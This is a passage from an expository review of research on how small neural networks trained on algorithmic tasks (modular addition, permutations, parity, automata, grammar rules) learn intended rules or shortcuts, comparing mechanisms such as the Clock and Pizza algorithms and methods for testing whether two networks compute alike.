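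Rounding errors could change whether an individual run grokked. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the last digits of the results. In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run grokked and the other did not. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the result for 19 of 100 seeds. The overall rate of grokking did not shift noticeably in either comparison. The task has only 100 possible pairs, and the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing was short, so larger networks may be less sensitive. But even in the larger experiments of Gu and colleagues, the seed accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the transition came. A single run is therefore weak evidence about whether a change in the task or the training causes grokking.

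Measurements also depend on when they are taken. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In simple networks without attention, the rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value and took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. In transformers, it was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Under two different limits on weight size, the ranks were similar at grokking, about 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12. Other quantities change earlier. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of the frequencies used for addition reached its final level about 1,700 steps before accuracy rose.

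Prakash and Martin continued training far past the point of generalization and found that test accuracy can fall back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect.

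## Can two networks give the same answers by different algorithms?

Researchers have found several different computations in networks that answer every pair in the same addition table correctly, so a perfect score isn't enough to tell how a network computes its answers. Some of the differences have no consequences, while others become apparent as soon as the inputs or the training change.

### Clock and Pizza

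The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm, because a clock hand adds hours the same way. They trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found another algorithm, which they named Pizza. It appeared when they fixed the attention so that each head weighted every token equally.

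Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. Clock then needs a multiplication, which learned attention can supply. Pizza instead takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. If *E*<sub>*a*</sub> is the point for *a* and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, as before, the average is

½(*E*<sub>*a*</sub> + *E*<sub>*b*</sub>) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

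The last bracket is a point at half the angle of the sum. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network can work out the sum from the direction of that line. To do this it has to double the angle, which it can do using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Networks can easily compute absolute values with ReLU, the operation between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero.

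The two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in Pizza is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the two sums apart. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but the factor can still be close to zero. Modulo 59 at frequency 1, it is 0.027 for numbers that are 29 apart.

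Several frequencies together can make up for this, because numbers that are almost opposite at one frequency are closer together at another. For addition modulo 7, the right answer gets these scores for the four pairs that sum to 1:

| Pair | Clock, any frequency | Pizza, *k* = 1 | Pizza, *k* = 2 | Pizza, *k* = 3 | Pizza, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
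| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

Zhong and colleagues observed the weakness by keeping only one circle of the Pizza network's embedding. Accuracy was 32.8% overall and dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%. The Clock network got every pair right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on *a* − *b*.

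The formulas also suggest two measurements for distinguishing the algorithms in a trained network. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of *a* affects a candidate's score in the same way as the same change to the embedding of *b*. It does in Pizza, because the network first adds the two embeddings. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The Pizza network scored 99.4% and the Clock network 33.4%. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score varies much less among pairs with the same difference than among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

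Zhong and colleagues then varied the share of learned attention continuously from none to full. As the share rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' criterion for a circle. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody worked out what those networks were computing.

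### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which they model on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine any number from 0 to 90. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a number that leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Such a list of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset.

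A neuron in an addition network can pick out a coset. Modulo 66, a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so its activation is the same for all numbers in a coset, which here means all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly in this way. A neuron of frequency 11 is most active at certain numbers and less active at their neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call the whole set on which it is active an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible sums, and the answer is the sum that best fits all the frequencies.

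They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with a fitted combination of simple waves and still get every answer right. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer; deeper layers needed extra terms. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. A theorem in the paper shows why so few frequencies can be enough. For addition modulo 113, if four frequencies are chosen at random, there is at least a one-half probability that the right answer outscores every wrong answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Twelve frequencies are enough to give the same guarantee for a modulus of a million.

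*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the architectures all compute the same map from two points on a circle to one point and differ only in the intermediate steps.

This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues found, because the two accounts describe the networks at different levels. Clock and Pizza both combine partial evidence from several frequencies, but only Clock multiplies its inputs, and only Pizza has scores that depend on *a* − *b*. These differences don't matter for working out how many frequencies a network needs, but they do matter for predicting which pairs it will get wrong after losing a circle.

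### A dispute over permutations

The researchers at least agree about what the networks trained on modular addition contain, but when two teams studied the same kind of network trained on permutations, they disagreed about that too.

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every element has an inverse. The network receives two permutations and has to output their combination, so the full table has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on 40% of the entries and tests on the other 8,640.

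According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, networks solve this task with matrices (square tables of numbers). Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Rotating a circle, as in modular addition, is a simple case of this. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them and compares the result with each candidate answer. The paper presents this as an algorithm for any finite group, although the matrices a network used and the order in which it learned them varied between runs.

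Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and concluded that it does not multiply matrices. They found neurons that each test one fact about the result, such as whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves that object to some intermediate place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place. The second permutation moves the object in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives the negative of that place's number. If the first permutation moves the object to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, the neuron receives 2 and −2, which cancel. If the two intermediate places differ, the total isn't zero, and the object does not end up in place 5. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing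 places are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

The permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 2 form a coset in the general sense of the word, so Stander and colleagues use the term "coset circuits". In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, most neurons had almost constant activations within each coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). Removing the neurons that didn't show this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

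They also ran experiments designed to break the circuit in predictable ways. When they reversed the sign of one permutation's contribution, accuracy fell to zero. When they reversed both signs, it stayed at 100%, as it should if the network relies only on whether the two contributions cancel. They then replaced ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so a neuron doesn't respond in some of the cases where the contributions don't cancel, and the network needs extra neurons to cover them. With the absolute value, a single neuron responds in all of these cases. The loss fell as expected, a result that nothing in the matrix account predicts.

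Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. The networks' scores correlate with the quantity that the matrix algorithm would compute, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets produces the same correlation. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 for even permutations (those produced by an even number of swaps) and −1 for odd ones.

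*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both readings had left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and offered an account that unifies them. The researchers tested this account by turning it into proofs about accuracy, a method explained in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running every input through a small network establishes its accuracy, but a proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation if it uses the proposed mechanism to handle many inputs together. An explanation that leaves out part of what the network does yields a weak guarantee or none. A weak guarantee does not prove an explanation wrong, however, because the proof has to allow for the worst case, and small irregularities in different components can add up to a large possible error.

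The proofs supported the unified account for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs gave no useful guarantee did not fit the account at all. The account is therefore a well-tested description of many, but not all, networks trained on this task.

These networks had a single hidden layer, the researchers could run every possible input, and the mathematics was well understood. The early evidence still misled some researchers, because it consisted largely of correlations that both accounts predicted. To make a convincing claim about a network's mechanism, researchers need to name a rival explanation and run an experiment for which the two predict different results, such as replacing ReLU with the absolute value. They also need to state how many networks the claim covers. McCracken and colleagues, for instance, extend their single algorithm from addition to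 permutations by relying on the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues, which depends on an interpretation that the 2024 paper describes as incomplete.

### Fewer layers than steps

An addition table has a fixed number of entries, but many other algorithmic tasks allow inputs of any length. Two mechanisms for such a task can agree on every input up to some length and disagree on longer ones.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such tasks in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its present state and the symbol. The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd, and switches between them at every 1. The obvious way to follow an automaton through *T* symbols takes *T* sequential steps. A transformer processes all the symbols together, usually in far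 fewer than *T* layers. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than *T*.

One such solution combines steps before their starting state has been computed. Each symbol corresponds to a small table that lists the next state for every current state. One layer can merge the tables of neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next layer can merge the results into tables for four symbols, and so on. Seven layers cover 128 symbols, more than enough for a string of 100. The researchers proved that transformers can do this for every finite automaton.

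Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the 1s and the rest of the layer can convert the count to "even" or "odd". For a large class of automata, a constant number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Tracking five objects through arbitrary permutations falls outside this class, and a constant-depth solution would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

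These constructions give the right answer on every string of up to *T* symbols, because a designer who knows *T* can include enough layers to merge all the tables or, for parity, a conversion for every total from 0 to *T*. No test on such strings could therefore distinguish the resulting network from the step-by-step procedure. A "shortcut" here uses fewer layers and need not be a wrong rule, whereas a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues fails on OOD inputs by definition.

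Trained networks can fall short of the constructions. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% in-distribution accuracy, although training was unstable. For parity, each symbol in training was a 1 with probability one half. Accuracy fell further the more the test probability differed from one half.

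The likely reason is that the networks count the 1s and then convert the count to even or odd. In a string of 100 random bits, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so a network trained on such strings has almost no examples from which to learn that 80 is even. The researchers checked accuracy against the number of 1s and found that the errors did occur at counts that were rare in training. A step-by-step procedure doesn't have this weakness because it never uses the count. The network had learned only part of the conversion, so its shortcut in the sense of fewer layers had also become a shortcut in the usual sense.

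The networks also failed on longer strings, partly because they had not been trained on the later positions. When the positions were shifted at random so that training covered every position used in the test, the results improved but were still not perfect.

Liu, Ash and colleagues restored the step-by-step solution by giving the network a scratchpad, so that it outputs each intermediate state and can use that state as input for the next step. They also added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. The network then needs only the last state it wrote and the next symbol to find the next state, however long the string is. These transformers kept perfect accuracy on the altered distributions and on longer strings. They are slower, because they must write *T* states one after another instead of processing the whole string in one pass.

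In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) later studied transformers that write out intermediate states. They trained the transformers on sequences of elements from groups with 60 members. They divided the elements into subsets, drew each training sequence from a single subset, and tested on sequences that mixed subsets. The transformers handled these mixtures perfectly, although a rule that uses only the input sequence would have had no training on them. The researchers also examined the neurons, because they recognized that good out-of-distribution results alone could not rule out some other shortcut. In the most important of the later layers, they could assign 90% of the neurons to a particular state, and those neurons became active when the automaton should enter that state.

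### Two ways to track a permutation

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found two mechanisms in networks that don't write out intermediate steps. They trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to give the arrangement after each permutation. Some models learned what the paper calls the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring permutations in blocks that double in length from layer to layer, much like the merging of tables above.

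Other models learned a parity-associative algorithm. They first work out whether the combined permutation is even or odd by counting how many of the permutations being combined are odd. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, 60 of the 120 for five objects. They then find the right one among the rest by a process that also works in blocks that double in size. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms.

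To tell the two algorithms apart, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at a chosen layer. In models with the associative algorithm, the stretch they had to restore to bring back the original answer grew exponentially with depth. In models with the parity-associative algorithm, restoring a shorter stretch at the middle layers brought back part of the answer but left its parity wrong. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the parity from a network's activations. It succeeded at early layers in models with the parity-associative algorithm, but only at the last layer or not at all in models with the associative algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that worked step by step. They caution that a model that matches all these signs could still be doing something more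 complicated.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the training length, and then accuracy dropped steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did, and when they began to fail, they got the parity and the arrangement wrong at the same length. The parity-associative models got the arrangement wrong first and could still give the correct parity on longer sequences, so the second stage of their algorithm was evidently more fragile. Tests on sequences of the training length alone would have shown no difference between the two kinds of model.

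### One algorithm, more or fewer neurons

Networks can implement even the same algorithm in different ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules. They use "learning rule" to mean both how a training signal is computed for each neuron and how those signals are turned into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same circle-based algorithm, but the number of neurons implementing it varied widely.

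With the standard learning rule, some neurons received much weaker signals than others. Weight decay gradually shrank the outgoing weights of these neurons, and about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up almost unused. The rest did the computation, with a spread of weights equivalent to about 154 equally strong neurons. Rescaling each neuron's signal to the same size, without changing its direction, raised the equivalent number to about 254, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

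The difference affected how the networks responded to later damage, pruning and training. Networks that spread the computation over nearly all their neurons performed better after Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. Networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons could lose more neurons in deliberate pruning. They also learned subtraction about twice as fast when training continued on that task, largely by using neurons that had been unused. Neither form is better in every respect, and testing a network on addition would not have shown which form it had.

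### Measuring sameness

Researchers reverse-engineered most of the mechanisms above by hand. Three papers from 2026 try to measure whether two mechanisms are the same, and each uses a different idea of sameness.

Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, starts with two systems that give identical answers to every modular addition question, with identical confidence. One is a lookup table that stores a separate list of scores for each pair of inputs (*a*, *b*), and the other uses one shared rule for all pairs. Lžičař distinguishes them by how many independent small changes each allows in its predictions. For every pair, a system produces *p* scores, one for each candidate answer. Adding the same amount to all *p* scores does not affect the predictions, which leaves *p* − 1 independent changes. The lookup table can make these separately for each of its *p*² pairs, which gives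 *p*²(*p* − 1). The shared rule has only one list of scores, which depends on how far a candidate is from *a* + *b*. Changing the list changes the predictions for every pair, so the total is *p* − 1. Modulo 7, the totals are 294 and 6.

Lžičař obtained both numbers from the same trained network, 294 when any of the weights could change and 6 when only changes shared by all pairs were allowed. Untrained networks with random weights gave the same two results, so the count cannot show which mechanism training has produced. Before counting, a researcher must specify which changes the mechanism permits, and that requires separate evidence.

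Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. To calibrate their method, they needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

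Their method creates further variants of two networks by altering parts that play no causal role in the answers, then compares activations. Two networks score close to 1 if their activations are at least as similar to each other as to those of their own variants. Networks built from the same solution scored high. The average score was 0.43 among different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The scores therefore separated the six solutions and reflected which were related.

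The method requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, so researchers must already have partly traced the circuit. It also assumes that if two networks use the same algorithm, a linear transformation can largely convert the activations of one into those of the other. This assumption held for the variants of six known programs, but networks that learned their solutions in training might implement one algorithm in more varied ways.

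*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks' weights directly, without running the networks on any data. Its measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. To make this feasible, the paper uses networks in which multiplication replaces the usual operations between layers, so the whole network is a polynomial. The measure counts some inputs more than others, as if inputs were drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

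Tensor similarity doesn't depend on somebody choosing the right test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Measures that rely on ordinary pictures missed this change, but tensor similarity detected it. However, tensor similarity compares only the functions that networks compute, not the steps they take. Lžičař's lookup table and shared rule produce the same scores on every pair, so a measure of this kind restricted to those pairs would treat them as the same. The calculation also can't be done for ordinary transformers, because they aren't polynomials.

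### When an unintended mechanism matters

A network with an unexpected mechanism may be just as good as one with the mechanism its designers intended. The difference matters only if some possible input or later training would make the two networks behave differently.

Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible inputs. If a Pizza network answers all of them correctly, it gives the same answers as a Clock network, and anyone who needs only sums modulo 59 can use either. The parity networks of Liu, Ash and colleagues may not match the step-by-step rule on every valid input. For example, a network that has learned to convert only the common counts of ones to parity may give a different answer from the rule for a string of 100 bits with 80 ones. If it had learned to convert every count up to 100, its answers would differ from the rule's only on longer strings, which would not matter to someone who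 never uses them.

Further training can reveal a difference between two mechanisms that give the same answers on every current input. The "fake grokked" networks of He and colleagues, for example, did not fail until training continued on new facts. Their unintended mechanism mattered only because the researchers wanted the networks to keep learning.

To apply this test, a researcher must decide what counts as possible. With a small table, the researcher can run every input. When strings can be any length, running every input is impossible, and nobody can try every kind of later training, so the researcher has to use what is already known about the network to predict where its mechanism will fail.

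## What decides whether training finds the rule or the shortcut?

Training can favor one rule over another even when both fit the training data equally well. The clearest proof comes from the copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. The intended rule is to copy the token after the earlier trigger, but copying the middle token also works as long as the two stretches of filler are equally long. The paper shows that varying this length from one training sequence to the next can lead a network to learn the intended rule, even though the two stretches still match within each sequence and the shortcut stays correct.

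### Varying the gap

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that came after it. In the paper's analysis, the first steps of gradient descent strengthen both this mechanism and the shortcut by creating two kinds of links.

A positional link directs attention from the position of the second trigger to the position of the token to copy. With a gap of three filler tokens, it leads from position 9 to position 5, and with a gap of four, from position 11 to position 6. A content link directs attention from a trigger to the token that follows an earlier copy of it, at any position. Sequences with different gaps strengthen different positional links but the same content link, so varying the gap spreads the positional signal over many links while the content signal accumulates in one.

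The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with the content link. If *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the ratio is

*R* = max(*q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ(*q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

The division by ℓ is there because attention starts out spread evenly over all the tokens, so a longer sequence adds less to each link. For gaps that occur equally often, the shares cancel and only the values of 1/ℓ matter:

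| Gaps in training | Largest 1/ℓ | Sum of 1/ℓ | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.333 | 1.218 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.100 | 0.489 | 0.20 |

The paper proves that this ratio has two thresholds, both of order 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of different trigger tokens. The trained network copies correctly for every combination of gaps if the ratio is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if it is above the upper one. The number of triggers matters because each trigger needs its own content link and occurs in only 1/*N* of the examples. The theorem gives only the scale of the thresholds, so it can't be used to determine whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for a given number of triggers. In an experiment with two triggers, the link from position 9 to position 5 dominated after training on gaps of three alone, and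 the content links dominated after training on gaps from three to eight.

Widening the range of gaps lowers the ratio very slowly if the range starts with short gaps. With ten triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/10, a range of equally common gaps has to extend to 12,367 if it starts at 1, but only to 26 if it starts at 10. Longer sequences take more computation to process. If the computation grows with the square of the gap, the training set that meets a threshold of 1/*N* with the least computation uses gaps from 1 to *N*, each with a frequency proportional to its length. With four triggers and a threshold of 1/4, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data.

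The proof covers a one-layer network that takes a single large gradient step for each of its two weight matrices. The network is also given the identity of the previous token at every position, which an ordinary transformer would need an earlier layer to find. To see whether the result depends on these simplifications, the researchers trained three-layer transformers, updating all weights together over many steps. Wider ranges of gaps again improved accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps, and the networks mistakenly copied the middle token less often. The transition was more gradual than in the simplified network.

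### When a more reliable shortcut helps

In the copying task, the shortcut never fails during training. In the parity task of Chou and Hoang, it sometimes does, because the parity of the largest of the five numbers matches that of their sum on only a chosen share of the training lists. One might expect networks to hold on to a shortcut more firmly when it is more reliable. One-layer networks with one head did, but two-layer networks with two heads did the opposite. The table counts the networks, out of 30 seeds, that at some point in training got all 2,048 disagreeing test lists right:

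| Training lists on which the shortcut is right | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang explain the two-layer result by shortcut saturation. A network first learns the shortcut, which is easier than adding up all five numbers. Once the network answers the agreeing lists correctly and confidently, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. The disagreeing lists still produce large errors, so they cause most of the later weight changes. A two-layer network has spare capacity to learn the parity computation from these errors, whereas a one-layer network would have to build it from the weights that already carry out the shortcut.

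The order of events in training fits this account. In the two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90%, accuracy on disagreeing lists first fell to nearly zero and then, in most runs, rose to 100%. Early on, attention ranked the numbers by size almost perfectly. The rank correlation peaked at 0.98 on average and dropped to 0.68 by the end of training. In the networks trained at 50%, it peaked at only about 0.3, so they never had a strong shortcut to replace.

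The size of the gradients is weaker evidence than it looks. Chou and Hoang point out that at 90% the disagreeing lists should produce at least nine times as much gradient as the agreeing ones. But there are nine agreeing lists for every disagreeing one, so if the two average gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel at a ratio of nine and the weights stop moving. The trapped one-layer, one-head networks were close to this state. Their ratio was 8.8, and their gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The ratio in the two-layer, two-head networks averaged 16.8, but that was measured at the end of training, when most of them had already changed their rule, so it may be a result of the change rather than its cause.

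A competing explanation does not involve saturation. At 50%, as in Dong's parity task, a rule that ignores any of the numbers is practically useless, so learning part of the full rule hardly lowers the loss, and gradient descent has little signal to follow, with or without a shortcut. At 90%, the parity of the largest number does predict the label. A network that learns this shortcut also learns to tell odd numbers from even ones, which the full rule also requires. Imbalance would then help because learning this first step towards the rule lowers the loss.

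Chou and Hoang's own variations of the task fit the rival explanation at least as well. In one, the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. None of the two-layer, two-head networks generalized when the shortcut was right a third of the time, which is chance. But 90% of them did when it was right half the time, and 93% did when it was right only 15% of the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that any imbalance allows one group of examples to saturate. Yet a network that relies on a shortcut that is right half the time minimizes its loss by being about 50% confident, which leaves the loss well above zero on lists where the shortcut and the rule agree. At 15%, the first number only makes one of the three answers unlikely and doesn't help distinguish between the other two. The first number is informative in both cases, which is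 all the rival explanation requires.

In another variation, the numbers ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, and all ten two-layer, two-head networks generalized even at 50%, so saturation isn't necessary for learning the rule when the task is easier. The rival explanation doesn't account for every result either, because ten of the 30 one-layer, one-head networks found the rule at 50% in the original task without any useful first step. Chou and Hoang report correlations and leave causal experiments to later work. One such experiment would teach two-layer networks to label single numbers as odd or even before training them on balanced lists. If they then learned the rule, saturation would be unnecessary in the original task too.

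Networks that reached the rule did not always keep it. When Chou and Hoang made weight decay four times as strong, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90% reached a perfect score on the disagreeing lists, but 15 of those 21 later fell back almost entirely to the shortcut. This would fit the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues if the shortcut needs smaller weights than the rule. The benefit of a second layer is also less general than that of imbalance. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, a one-layer configuration generalized in 50% of runs, more often than any two-layer configuration.

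### How reliable a feature is and how easy it is to use

Whether training rewards a shortcut is a separate question from whether the shortcut later causes failures. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives exact conditions for each. Li's classifier receives two signals, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of their weighted sum. The first signal has the same correlation γ with the label in all data. The second, the shortcut, has correlation ρ<sub>train</sub> in the training data and ρ<sub>test</sub> in the test data. A signal with correlation ρ matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

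If the first signal is always right, training with weight decay still gives the shortcut some positive weight whenever ρ<sub>train</sub> is above zero, but less than it gives the first signal, so the classifier makes no mistakes on any data. If the first signal is imperfect, the classifier switches to the shortcut once ρ<sub>train</sub> exceeds γ. Then, if ρ<sub>test</sub> is below γ, it does worse on test data than the first signal alone would, and if ρ<sub>test</sub> is below zero, it does worse than chance.

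In one of Li's examples, γ is 0.55 and ρ<sub>train</sub> is 0.80, so the first signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. A classifier trained on enough of this data follows the shortcut. The same classifier is right 85% of the time if ρ<sub>test</sub> is 0.70, which is still more accurate than the first signal, but only 35% of the time if ρ<sub>test</sub> is −0.30. Knowing that a classifier uses a shortcut is therefore not enough to predict that it will fail.

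In an algorithmic task with correct labels, the intended rule is always right, so γ = 1. By Li's result, a network should then never switch to a shortcut, but many do. Li's model gives the classifier both signals directly, whereas a real network has to compute a signal, such as the parity of a sum or the depth of a bracket, before it can use it.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this second factor availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, and distinguish it from predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label. To vary the two separately, they generated inputs from two hidden features. Each feature had its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the researchers made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number. The intended feature indicated the correct label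 90% of the time. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier.

When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear operation such as ReLU was enough to produce it.

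Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for wide networks with a single ReLU layer, using several approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the other. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification of the 90% feature. The formula shows which feature the network favors, but not by how much.

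In image tasks, the researchers could change availability without changing the labels. They trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. When they made the background smaller or removed its colour, the networks classified birds with mismatched backgrounds more accurately.

The copying theorem describes another way to change availability, which is to widen the range of gaps. This makes position harder to use, because the network needs a separate link for each gap. Position and content are still equally predictive, because both identify the right token in every training sequence.

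Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on the shortcut, whereas Chou and Hoang found that a second layer often helped networks escape it. The tasks could explain the difference. Both features in Hermann and colleagues' task are simple to read from the input, so the intended one doesn't require additional layers. The parity of a sum in Chou and Hoang's task takes more computation, which a second layer may make easier. Hermann and colleagues also used fully connected networks, while Chou and Hoang used transformers. Depth and weight decay also influenced which rule networks learned in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' bracket experiment, so neither has the same effect across tasks.

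### Learning a grammar rule from another task

A rule can also become more available because the network needs something similar for another task. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found this in the question-formation task that Murty and colleagues had used. Every training question in that task fits both the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and the correct, hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary.

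The original training data contained a second task, repeating a statement unchanged. The statements could be centre-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The question examples excluded such sentences because the two rules give different results on them. Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples and varied only the statements in the repetition task, with 50 seeds for each version.

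All the networks formed familiar questions perfectly. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule, even when they had other statements to repeat. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Qin and colleagues argue that these statements made the rule more useful. They didn't make it more predictive, because repeating a statement gives no information about how to form a question. To predict the verb in a centre-embedded sentence, a network has to remember a subject several words back, and representing the sentence's structure helps it do so. In simpler sentences, the verb directly follows its subject, so the previous word is often enough to predict it.

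Mixing the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect, but in some runs accuracy on the disagreement inputs swung up and down until the end. Runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on those inputs, whatever the mixture. When 10% of the statements were of the simpler kind, runs that differed only in their seed reached both outcomes. Averaging over seeds can therefore give an accuracy that no stable run reached.

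Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the statements. With fewer than about 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With roughly 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. However, when 99% of the statements were of the simpler kind, more variety in the remaining 1% led networks to settle on the linear rule instead.

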